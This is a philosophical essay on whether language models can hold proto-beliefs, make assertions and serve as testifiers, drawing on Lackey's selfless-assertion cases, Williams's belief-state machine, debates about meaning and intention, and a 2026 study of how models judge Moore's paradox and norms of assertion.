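# Whether language models can hold proto-beliefs and act as testifiers

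## Belief, assertion and testimony: the background

A language model is a network trained to predict text, and developers build a chatbot by training such a network further to hold conversations. People now learn from chatbots much as they learn from one another, by asking a question and believing the answer. When a person answers, she normally believes what she says and presents it as true, and her hearer takes her word for it. How much of this applies to a language model depends on what belief, assertion and testimony are, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

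A user who doesn't know the capital of Chad asks a chatbot what it is. The chatbot correctly answers "N'Djamena", and she believes it without checking. Does she now know what the capital is, and does she know it on the chatbot's word?

Several steps lie between the network and the user's knowledge, and evidence about one does not automatically settle the next. The model may have an internal state that differs systematically between true and false statements about Chad, a property called truth-sensitivity. That state may or may not function enough like a belief to count as a proto-belief, a term with no settled definition. The output "N'Djamena" may be an assertion or only text that looks like one, and whether it is testimony is a further question. Even if it is not testimony, the user may still gain knowledge from it, just as someone who reads a thermometer learns the temperature without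 anyone telling her.

According to the sceptical argument summarised in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), chatbots cannot assert because sincere assertion or testimony requires a speaker who believes the claim and intends to communicate it, and chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes how an enthusiast for language models might reply that the missing belief doesn't matter. The enthusiast could accept the name "quasi-assertion" for the output but argue that the conceptual point about belief does not show that quasi-assertion passes on knowledge differently. The article quotes a comparison with airport loudspeakers. If an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why is the same announcement over the same loudspeaker not an assertion when a computer makes it?

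One can also resist the argument by claiming that the model has something close enough to a belief. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, whom *Chatbot apologies* quotes, think it likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". This defence is compatible with denying that testimony needs belief, but the two call for different evidence. Experiments on a network can help show whether it has something like a belief, since that depends on what the network does, but they can't decide whether testimony needs belief, which is mostly a matter of thinking about human speakers.

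### How a chatbot comes to answer

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in making a chatbot. In the first, pre-training, the network processes text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its prediction error. A network that predicts well will assign a high probability to the beginning of "N'Djamena" after the words "The capital of Chad is". This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. For example, it might continue a question about Chad with more quiz questions.

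Fine-tuning, which is further training, turns the base model into one people can talk to. Developers first train it on example prompts and responses, which teach it the format of conversation. They then use people's rankings of alternative responses to adjust the network to favour outputs that are helpful, honest and harmless. Human approval is an imperfect proxy for truth, since people may rank a confident error highly if they don't notice it. Still, this stage gives accuracy a role in shaping the network that it does not obviously have in text prediction alone.

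Fine-tuning can also be the main source of what a chatbot states. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of the stock denial of consciousness that many chatbots produce. The denial was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the small, curated set of example dialogues, and training on people's preferences then suppressed the alternatives. Šekrst argues that such a statement is evidence for what it reports only if it meets conditions of reference and causation drawn from the epistemology of testimony. The answer "N'Djamena" presumably has a better source, because it goes back to many people who wrote about Chad and knew its capital.

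When the user types her question, the network converts each token into a list of numbers and recalculates those lists layer by layer, using the surrounding tokens. These numbers are the activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. Researchers can record the activations and train a probe, a small classifier, to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present; to show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. They also reject the inference that because pre-training rewards predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all a model does. They call this the redescription fallacy, which confuses a system's training objective with a full description of what the system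 does.

### Belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case or regard it as true. This is broader than everyday usage, in which "I believe so" often signals doubt or reflection. Most beliefs are dull and rarely come to mind. One example in Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) is that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. The object of a belief is a proposition, the thing a sentence expresses, so an English sentence and its German translation can express the same belief. A belief is therefore more than a habit of completing one particular string of words.

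Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists hold that someone who believes that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad has a stored representation with that content, and that this representation plays the right role. That role includes being available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes a geographical claim, for example, tends to assent to it when asked, to be surprised by an atlas that says otherwise, and to rely on it when making plans. On this view, internal machinery matters only because it sustains the pattern.

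Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reveals patterns that would be hard to find by studying its physics or design.

The choice between these accounts changes what an investigator should look for. A representationalist has reason to study activations, whereas a dispositionalist will want to know how the chatbot responds when someone rephrases the question or insists that the capital is Abéché. Interpretationism requires comparatively little for belief. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs, which many people find implausible, and both he and Davidson allow that there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about which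 of several interpretations is correct.

Many philosophers, whichever account of belief they favour, also describe it by its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of the usual candidates: perception and inference produce beliefs, beliefs combine with desires to produce intentions, and a belief leads to an assertion in conditions that favour sincerity. A chatbot's answer looks like such an assertion, but whether it is one is part of the dispute, so we cannot simply infer a belief from it.

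An internal state also has to do more than covary with the world to count as a belief. Fred Dretske gives the example of a marine bacterium whose internal magnets align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, they guide it down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to it. Dretske grants that the magnets represent the direction of safer water but denies that the bacterium has full beliefs, because it lacks an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regards how rich this set must be as largely a question of terminology. This view leaves room for proto-beliefs, but it also suggests that one should say which features of belief a state has before calling it a proto-belief.

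### Assertion

To assert is to claim that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits Gottlob Frege with separating the content of an utterance from its assertoric force. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" says the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. Similarly, a chatbot could produce "the capital of Chad is N'Djamena" as a line in a short story, and nobody would take that as a claim about Chad.

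One influential family of theories defines assertion by the rule that governs it. Timothy Williamson proposes that one must assert only what one knows. This explains why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds odd, and why it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that her lottery ticket lost when one knows only the odds. Critics find the rule too strict. Someone who reads 4.35 off a clock that stopped days ago, and who happens to be right, does not know the time, yet it seems fine for her to answer "4.35" when asked.

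A weaker rule is that one should assert only what is true. A man who says he has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it, breaks this rule, but it is hard to see what he did wrong. Others propose that one should assert only what one has justification to believe, which permits his remark. This norm does not require the speaker to hold the belief, so some of its defenders add that requirement. The weakest of the usual candidates is the belief norm, that one should assert only what one believes. The standard objection is that it allows people to assert things on a hunch.

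Experiments on ordinary speakers have not quite settled which norm governs assertion. John Turri asked people about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and most answered that she should not tell her guest she owns one, which favours a norm requiring truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel noted that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong, and that asking what she "should" say differs from asking what she "may" say. When they changed both the story and the question, most people gave the opposite answer. Markus Kneer also found that justification predicted people's judgments better than knowledge did, and that people did not accept a hunch as sufficient grounds for assertion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest studies favour norms that do not require truth, but more work is needed.

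Language models seem to apply a different standard. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined what several models would allow a fictional speaker, Robin, to say in twelve situations, and compared the results with four candidate sets of rules, of which the belief norm fitted best. Nearly all the models allowed Robin to assert that a skywalk is unsafe on the grounds that she believes it is, even against her evidence, which a justification norm forbids. These results concern how models picture a human speaker and leave open whether the models' own outputs follow any such norm.

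On theories that say assertion is governed by a belief norm, an assertion that breaks the norm is still an assertion, as lies are. The norm alone therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot without beliefs makes no assertions. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that only something capable of belief can be subject to the norm.

The commitment account explains assertion by its effect on the speaker's standing with other people. Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to taking a binding oath, because the speaker becomes liable to penalties if the claim is false. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, distinguishes two components of commitment. The first is accountability: others may criticise the speaker, and think less of her as an informant, if her claim turns out to be false. The second is discursive responsibility, the expectation that she will defend the claim against legitimate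 challenges or take it back. If she says only "I guess it's N'Djamena", she can dismiss the question "Is that true?" by replying that she does not know, but she cannot do this after a flat "It's N'Djamena". Marsili adds that the speaker must take on the commitment by explicitly presenting the proposition as true.

The commitment account doesn't mention belief, which might make it easier to apply to chatbots, but it raises a different difficulty. A chatbot can give reasons when challenged and can withdraw an answer, though it is much less clear what it would mean for a chatbot to bear the consequences of having been wrong.

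### Testimony

Testimony here means telling that lets a hearer come to know or justifiably believe something on the speaker's word. Some philosophers equate it with assertion. C. A. J. Coady's definition also requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence or authority to state the matter truly and that the statement address someone in need of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which the speaker reasonably intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, in which the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey it. "N'Djamena" comes closer to being hearer testimony, although hearer testimony still requires an act of communication.

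Hardly anyone doubts that testimony is a major source of knowledge. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony, and notes that the main disputes concern how and when we learn from others. The oldest of these disputes is whether a hearer needs independent reasons to trust the speaker.

Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, think a hearer must have positive reasons to regard testimony as reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. One objection is that nobody could check enough testimony without relying on more of it. Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. But small children seem to learn from their parents even though they lack the experience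 to have such reasons. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel also seems to learn from the answer, though she may have little reason to trust that stranger in particular.

Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, and that they have some sense of when not to. The usual objection is that this view permits gullibility, since it would justify believing an anonymous blogger or, in an example of Lackey's, a notebook in apparent English that aliens have dropped on the road.

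Whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony matters more to an anti-reductionist than to a reductionist. A reductionist can assess the user's belief about Chad by asking what she knows of the chatbot's record on similar questions, and the answer may be much the same whether the output is testimony or an instrument reading. For an anti-reductionist, the presumption in favour of belief applies to testimony. Reid based that presumption on a natural human disposition to be truthful, which does not obviously extend to a network whose dispositions come from text prediction and human rankings.

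Many epistemologists also hold that a hearer can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it too. Knowledge is usually taken to require belief, so on this view a chatbot with no beliefs about Chad could not give the user testimonial knowledge of Chad's capital, however reliable its answers. The main reason to doubt this view comes from Lackey's cases of human speakers who seem to pass on knowledge they do not have.

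## Whether a testifier must believe what it says

On one view, testimony passes knowledge from one person to another without creating any, so a hearer can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it too. Jennifer Lackey, in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999), compares this to a common view of memory, on which memory preserves a belief over time but does not produce new knowledge. On this view of testimony, if Tom tells Ana that the library shuts at six, Ana can know it only because Tom, or someone before him, already did.

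Lackey separates two versions of the idea. On the stronger version, every speaker in a chain of testimony must know what they pass on. On the weaker version, at least the first speaker must know it. Suppose the librarian tells Tom the closing time, and Tom, who doubts her, repeats it to Ana. The stronger version implies that Ana cannot learn the closing time from Tom, but the weaker version does not rule this out.

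Besides knowing what she says, a speaker traditionally has to be sincere, meaning that she believes it. This condition comes from the dominant "belief view of testimony", which Philosophy Now's review of Lackey's *Learning from Words* describes as the view that statements are merely a means for speakers to express their private beliefs. If hearers learn from the speaker's belief rather than from her words, they have nothing to learn from when she lacks that belief. A chatbot with no beliefs would fail the sincerity condition as well as the knowledge condition.

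### Speakers who do not believe their own words

Lackey's best-known counterexample concerns Stella, a devoutly Christian primary-school teacher who believes in creationism. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she thinks she ought to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. Her pupils take her word for it and, Lackey argues, come to know it. If Lackey is right, a speaker can give others knowledge without believing what she says. On the usual view that knowledge requires belief, it follows that she can do so without knowing it herself.

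Lackey calls this kind of statement a selfless assertion. Her definition, which Milić (2017) quotes, has three parts. First, purely non-epistemic reasons, meaning those unrelated to evidence, such as Stella's faith, keep the speaker from believing the proposition. Second, she is aware that all the available evidence supports it very well. Third, she asserts it because of that support, without believing it. Stella is therefore quite unlike someone who says whatever suits her, since she follows the evidence in what she tells the class, even though she doesn't believe it herself.

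In another of Lackey's cases, which sotto voce's blog post *Testimony Without a Testifier* recounts, the speaker lacks the relevant belief and, unlike Stella, has no grasp of the evidence that could make up for it. Because of a brain injury, when Bertha sees a deer, she believes that it is a horse but says that it was a deer. Her neighbour Henry asks what she saw on a hiking trail, and she answers that she saw a deer. She did see one, and Henry has good evidence that her reports are reliable. Lackey concludes that Henry knows there was a deer, although Bertha believes it was a horse.

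Lackey also describes a speaker who knows what she says but fails to give her hearer knowledge. Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca, which is true and which she believes. But she is starting a whale-watching business and would have said so even if she hadn't seen one. Phil believes her and happens to be right, yet he does not seem to know. A defender of the traditional view can handle this case fairly easily by saying that a sincere speaker must say something because she believes it, not just believe what she says. Bertha's case is harder to handle because her words are reliable even though they don't come from a true belief.

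Lackey therefore rejects the belief view in favour of a statement view, according to which a hearer learns by understanding and accepting the speaker's words. The speaker need only make reliable statements. Bertha's statement is reliable because she would not have reported a deer if there had been none, whereas Jill would have reported an orca whether or not there was one. The hearer must also be open to evidence against the speaker. Lackey's example is Bill, who does not gain knowledge even from reliable statements because he trusts Jill so compulsively that no evidence could make him doubt her.

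Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, also uses selfless assertion to argue against the rule that one must assert only what one knows, because a speaker can assert what she does not know without deserving criticism. Lackey proposes instead that it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, whether or not she does believe it, and Stella meets this standard.

*Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) ties assertion even less closely to the speaker's own state of mind. It holds that someone who asserts something to inform others must help them believe what she thinks they have warrant to believe in their own situation, which may differ from hers. This fits Stella rather well, since she does not use her own faith to judge what her pupils should believe. The article also raises a puzzle about the word "sincere": either sincerity is not a norm on assertion, or it does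 not require asserting only what one believes. Stella is sincere in some sense, since she is not trying to mislead anyone, so the traditional condition needs to specify which sense it requires.

### Attempts to save the traditional view

The most direct way to resist these cases is to deny that Stella lacks the belief. In *Selfless assertions*, Turri reports four experiments in which people judged that selfless asserters both believe and know what they assert. This is awkward for Lackey, because her example depends on readers agreeing that Stella gives her pupils knowledge while assuming that she does not believe what she tells them. If readers think she does believe it, their agreement is no evidence against the belief view. The result does not show that selfless assertion is impossible, though. People may ascribe belief loosely to a teacher who speaks with authority, and the experiments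 do not affect Bertha's case, since she positively believes that the animal was a horse.

Other critics grant that Stella lacks the belief but doubt that she asserts that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She might be performing another speech act, such as reciting the syllabus, or asserting something else, such as that the evidence favours evolution. But Lackey's example is most naturally read as one in which Stella flatly states the claim, so if a pupil asked "Is that true?", she could hardly reply that she had never claimed it was.

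One could also say that Stella knows humans evolved from *Homo erectus* without believing it. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief, and Stella seems a good example for them because she has excellent evidence, understands it, and gives the right answer because of it. This view preserves the requirement that a testifier know what she says, but not the requirement that she believe it.

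Critics who accept the usual view of knowledge have a better reply. As Carter and Nickel explain, they point out that someone earlier in the chain from which Stella learned about evolution does know that it is true. The pupils' knowledge could then have started with a biologist and reached them through Stella, as the weaker version of the transmission view allows. This seems right about the case as Lackey tells it, but critics who give this reply have already given up the claim that the person speaking to you must believe what she says.

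The story can also be told without the biologist. Peter Graham imagines a teacher like Stella who discovers a fossil showing that a certain animal's ancestors once lived in the area, which nobody knew before. The teacher tells the pupils what the fossil shows but, being a creationist, does not believe it. If the pupils come to know it, they are the first people who do, so the teacher cannot be passing on someone else's knowledge.

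Horvath suggests a rule that is consistent with such cases: the first speaker must have access to some source of knowledge other than testimony, whether or not she gains knowledge from it. The fossil gives the teacher such access. Horvath thinks that even this rule is false, because a statement can sometimes put a hearer in a position to know something for which the speaker has no source of knowledge. His argument relies on a safety account of knowledge, which says roughly that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Someone who rejects that account can keep the rule, but it still does not require the speaker to believe what she says.

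A defender of the traditional view might instead credit the pupils' knowledge to the school, which chooses the curriculum, checks the textbooks and employs Stella to teach their contents. This helps explain why children may trust a teacher they met last week. It does not explain the fossil case, in which the discovery is in no textbook, or Henry's conversation with his neighbour, which involves no institution. For a chatbot, the same approach would credit the company that built it. A company may stand behind its product in general, but usually nobody there has considered what the chatbot told a particular user.

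The most serious reply is that reliable statements without belief are merely evidence. We can learn from someone's speech without taking her word for anything. If a man says in a hoarse voice that he feels fine, his visitor may learn that he has a cold. Perhaps Henry similarly uses Bertha's statements as reliable evidence of deer. Richard Moran, whom Goldberg quotes, describes testimony as a speaker's "guarantee" of the truth. An injury that happens to make Bertha's statements match the facts probably does not give Henry such a guarantee.

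This reply has some force against Bertha's case, though Henry doesn't know about the mismatch and thinks he is asking a neighbour what she saw. It is much weaker against Stella's, because Stella means her pupils to take her word for it, can answer their questions, and would be to blame if she taught them something false. A person can guarantee something while privately doubting it. The critic also can't simply define testimony so that it requires belief, because a liar in the witness box still testifies, which is why we can accuse her of false testimony. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Learning from Words* credits Lackey with effectively rebutting overly strict definitions, which fail to distinguish testimony in general from good testimony.

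### From the teacher to the machine

The blog sotto voce doubts that chatbots meet even Lackey's permissive standard, on which hearers learn from words and a chatbot's statements need only be reliable. Suppose a user asks what is wrong with her program, and the chatbot replies that there is an error in the loop on line 47. The chatbot would have sounded just as confident if it had been wrong, which on the blog's account makes it more like Jill than like Bertha.

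But Jill's problem is that she would have reported an orca even if there had been none, not that she used the wrong tone. So we should ask whether the chatbot would still have named line 47 if the error had been on line 52, which we can't tell from its uniform confidence. Its answer about Chad probably would have been different if the capital were Abéché, because most people writing about the country would have said so, and a network trained on their writing would presumably have learned that answer. But on a subject that few people have written about, it may well produce a plausible name whatever the truth is.

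The program example is also a problem for the transmission view. Many of the people whose writing went into the training data knew the capital of Chad, so one could perhaps treat the chatbot as a very indirect relay. But no one told the network about this user's loop, and, as sotto voce observes, neither the developers nor the people who gave feedback during training made the claim about line 47. If the user can still learn from the chatbot where the error is, the chatbot's reliability explains this better than any chain of people who knew.

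Lackey does not extend testimony to machines, however. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes her remark that "testimonial beliefs are acquired from persons", who have intentions, desires and goals. Lackey uses "person" broadly enough to include non-human animals, but not devices. Freiman also discusses Fricker, who calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a traveller who learns the voice is automated may still have good grounds for believing the announcement. On this view, people can gain knowledge from words that nobody has testified to, so even if Lackey is right that hearers learn from words, it does not follow that everything producing reliable words is a testifier.

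There is good reason to hesitate before moving from Stella to a language model, because the model may lack the capacity for belief altogether, while Stella and Bertha each lack only one particular belief. Stella does not believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she does believe that the evidence favours evolution, that her pupils ought to hear what the evidence supports, and that they will understand her. Her selfless assertion depends on these beliefs, because a selfless asserter is by definition aware of the evidence and speaks because of it. Bertha also has beliefs about the animals she sees, though they are wrong.

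Bernard Williams argues in *Problems of the Self* (1973) that having beliefs requires the capacity to be insincere. He imagines a machine that gathers information about its surroundings and prints out statements. It distinguishes what it asserts from what it only supposes for the sake of argument, and it moves from one internal state to another by something like inference. These states can be true or false, but Williams calls them "B states" rather than beliefs because the machine cannot be insincere. What it prints comes directly from its internal state, so a mismatch between the two would be a malfunction, not an attempt to deceive.

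For the same reason, Williams thinks we should put the machine's "assertions" in heavy scare quotes. He says our concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". Stella clearly passes this test, since she knows her words don't mirror her belief and decides to say them anyway. Bertha's case is less clear, because the mismatch comes from an injury rather than a decision.

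The course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) reports that Williams refuses to ascribe even "proto-beliefs" to the machine, though the term is the handout's, not his. If a proto-belief is a state that has some of the functions of belief, a B state is a fairly good candidate.

Williams claims that asserting requires the capacity to believe, and that believing requires the capacity to keep quiet or to say something else. These claims can be assessed separately, and the second is more doubtful. Someone who lost all ability to lie or keep quiet would presumably not stop believing that it is raining. A small child probably has beliefs about where her toys are before she can mislead anybody about them. Williams does allow that animals without language have beliefs, but only in an "impoverished" sense, and many people would not want to say that the child has beliefs only in that sense.

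One can reject that claim and still hold that anyone who asserts must be capable of belief. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, present this requirement as part of an objection to chatbot assertion, along with a requirement that the speaker be able to form intentions. They think it is too strong to require that a speaker believe what she asserts, because people lie, but they find it plausible that she must at least be able to believe or disbelieve it. Even a liar must have beliefs, because a lie misrepresents what she thinks.

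A chatbot may be less simple than the machine Williams had in mind. It can write that the capital of Chad is Abéché if a user asks for a false statement, and it can decline to answer. Neither ability is enough for insincerity. A system could follow an instruction to write something false without believing anything about Chad, much as an actor can deliver a false line about a country he has never heard of. To be insincere in Williams's sense, the chatbot would need a state that amounts to taking N'Djamena to be the capital, and would have to decide to say something else. Whether any language model works like this is partly an empirical question.

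Williams says his machine *knows* things, such as when an aircraft leaves. He thinks philosophers exaggerate how much knowledge requires because they picture an examiner checking whether someone else's true belief is well founded. More often we want someone who can tell us what we don't know, and a machine with reliably caused, true B states could do that. If he is right, a machine could meet the traditional view's condition that a testifier must know, and fail only the condition that it must be sincere. But Stella's case does most to undermine the sincerity condition, at least when sincerity means believing what one says.

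Stella does not believe what she teaches about human evolution, but her pupils still learn from her. So a chatbot's lack of a belief about the capital of Chad is not enough to disqualify it as a testifier. A testifier might still need some capacity for belief. More cases like Stella's would not settle that question, because any human speaker in her place would have that capacity.

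## What a speaker must be able to do to make an assertion

Williams and Bayne point out that someone can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" just to test a microphone. They also imagine ants that happen to spell out the sentence in sand. Neither the speaker nor the ants assert anything, although the speaker may well believe what she says. Philosophers disagree about what is missing. The ants' marks may have no meaning, and the ants don't intend to say anything to anyone. The speaker knows what her words mean but isn't using them to tell anyone about Chad, so the rules that govern assertion don't apply to her.

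### Meaningful words

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot's sentences have no more meaning than the ants' marks. They reason that what words mean on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

The main example for the first premise is Sita, who mistakes a cricket bat for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and her listeners naturally take her to be talking about it. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention fixes the meaning of "bat" even when all the other evidence favors the other meaning.

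The meaning of many other words also depends on the speaker's intentions. If Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is "quite tall", this is true if she means tall for his age and false if she means tall for a human being. If someone says "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a chatbot with no relevant intentions produced these sentences, there would be no fact about what it had said.

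Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this applies to a chatbot's other words as well as its ambiguous ones, because no string of letters means anything by itself. Words get their meanings from conventions, which differ between communities. "Boot" refers to footwear in Canadian English but can refer to part of a car in British English, and they think the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. Speakers can't mean whatever they like, though. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians who have no way of recognising what she intends.

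Other philosophers think that words get much of their meaning from the language community, so an individual speaker needs to contribute very little. Someone can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle because she learned it from people who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. They argue that a model belongs to a speech community whose uses of "Peano" lead back to the mathematician, and that it needs only a "light-weight intention" to continue using the name in the same way. If they are right, a chatbot's "N'Djamena" refers to the city because the name refers to it in the chatbot's training text.

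Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that this kind of deference sometimes works. Suppose Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind it concerns. If she later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her word "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant by it. But they think people rarely use ambiguous words in this way. A network also learns "bat" from huge numbers of writers who meant different things by it, so deferring to all of them would not determine which kind of bat it meant.

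This is a good objection when a sentence stands alone, but most of a chatbot's sentences are replies to a user. The user's question about Chad makes it clear that "capital" means a city and not a sum of money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves, in discussing "tall", set aside outputs whose interpretation comes from the user's prompt, and much of what chatbots produce is of this kind.

Sita's mistake about the bat is harder for the community view to explain, because her intention and the context suggest different meanings. But a network might have something that plays the same role as her intention. Its activations for "bat" depend on the surrounding words, so they could correspond to the animal even when every reader would think of cricket. The two sides disagree, in part, about whether such a state amounts to an intention.

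An asserter must also understand her words. Critics of chatbots object that a network trained only on text learns how words go together without learning what they are about. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly understand "red" by knowing how it relates to other words, and concepts such as infinity depend very little on the senses. Leading systems now also process images and sound. With the capital of Chad, a chatbot is not much worse placed than most people who know what it is, since they have never been there and learned about it from words.

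Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but thinks we treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. Mallory, Hattiangadi and Schoubye all allow that people can gain knowledge from these outputs.

### Intentions and other minds

There is some evidence that language models have states resembling intentions. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Eric Todd and colleagues, who found patterns of activation, called function vectors, that seem to represent tasks such as naming a country's capital. By altering these patterns, the researchers could make a network start or stop performing a task across a wide range of inputs. Function vectors resemble intentions in one important way, because they help bring about a result instead of recording how things are.

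However, someone can intend to name the capital without intending to tell anyone what it is, as a student does when she tests herself with flashcards. To show that a chatbot intends to inform the user, one would want evidence that it adapts its answer to that purpose. For example, if the user said they were looking at a map with no names on it, the chatbot should describe where the city is. A chatbot may well do this, but function vectors don't show that an intention to inform the user causes the change.

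On Paul Grice's account of communication, a speaker must have three intentions. Someone who tells a friend that the capital of Chad is N'Djamena must intend her to believe it, intend her to recognise that intention, and intend her to believe it partly because she recognises what he is trying to do. The third intention separates telling from other ways of getting someone to believe something. If he leaves an atlas open where she will see it, she may learn the same fact, but from the atlas rather than from him.

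Robert Stalnaker's account requires speakers to keep track of the "common ground", roughly what everyone in the conversation believes. A chatbot can satisfy either account only if it can represent what other people think. Early tests suggested that language models could do this, but Williams and Bayne report that more detailed studies found the ability brittle. In one, trivial changes to the test stories made models fail. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

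Even if chatbots still fail such tests, the requirement may be too strong. Williams and Bayne note that children under three arguably lack the abilities Grice's account requires, and that adults in conversation often rely on simple cues instead of reasoning about each other's thoughts. They suggest that some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs may be enough for a basic form of assertion. A chatbot can meet this standard much more easily, since it can explain what a capital is to a user who says she is seven and omit the explanation for a geographer.

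### Recognising the rules

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that a speaker who asserts the first half represents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. If she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it, the absurdity disappears. Someone who understands this has some grasp of what assertion requires of a speaker.

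The October 2026 study *Assertion and Belief* tested whether language models understand assertion. The researchers used eleven models from the open-weight Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, along with Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave the models 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", each with three different endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". The models had to say whether Robin, the fictional speaker, made sense.

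Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often and the contradiction least often, with Moore's sentence in between, as people do. Rewording Moore's sentence generally didn't make it more acceptable. But when Robin read the first half from a worksheet, acceptance of it rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. The same change raised acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Most models' judgments therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting something, not just on the words.

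The researchers then asked whether these judgments came from reasoning about the speaker. They used a mathematical model of conversation in which a speaker chooses from the sentences her rules allow and favours the more informative ones. If Robin is in situation *s*, the probability that she says sentence *u* is proportional to

A(*s*, *u*) / N(*u*)

Here A is 1 if her rules allow the sentence and 0 if they don't, and N is the number of situations under consideration in which the sentence is literally true. The listener learns more from a sentence that is true in fewer situations. Suppose Robin's rules allow two sentences, one true in two situations and the other in three. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/3, so she says the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

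The researchers compared four candidate speakers who differ only in the rules they follow. A "vanilla" speaker may say anything true. A "non-assertive" speaker may also claim anything true, but when she is reading aloud or teasing, she follows the rules of that activity instead. The other two share this exception, but one may assert only what her evidence justifies, and the other only what she believes.

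The researchers tested which candidate best matched each model's picture of Robin by having the model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences in twelve situations. The vanilla speaker was the best match for almost none of the models. With reasoning on, the K2 models matched the belief and evidence rules equally well, but the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models matched the belief rule best.

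But the models mostly did not use this rule when interpreting what Robin said. The researchers separately gave them Moore's sentence and asked which situation she was likely to be in. A consistent model would choose only situations in which, by its own ratings, she might say the sentence. With reasoning on, the models also accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which their own ratings ruled out her saying it, depending on the model family. The Qwen and Haiku models named Moore in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time, which suggests that they were recalling a familiar puzzle. However, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer. Larger proprietary models may also do better.

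Even perfect consistency would not show that the belief rule applies to the models' own statements, because someone can know a rule without being bound by it. A historian of duelling may know exactly when honour required a gentleman to issue a challenge, yet have no obligation to issue one. Nor does being bound by a rule require knowing it, since a tourist who has never heard of the local parking rules can still get a fine. The models described what Robin may say, and nothing in the experiment made them answerable to the same rule.

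A defender of chatbot assertion could appeal to Williams and Bayne's observation that chatbots, when they speak for themselves, largely conform to the norms of assertion, since they give reasons and withdraw claims in response to objections. Williams and Bayne infer that chatbots plausibly encode the norms at least implicitly, and some philosophers think that assertion requires only implicit understanding. But a speaker can conform to a rule, or recognise it, without being bound by it, just as someone who has never signed a contract may happen to do everything it requires.

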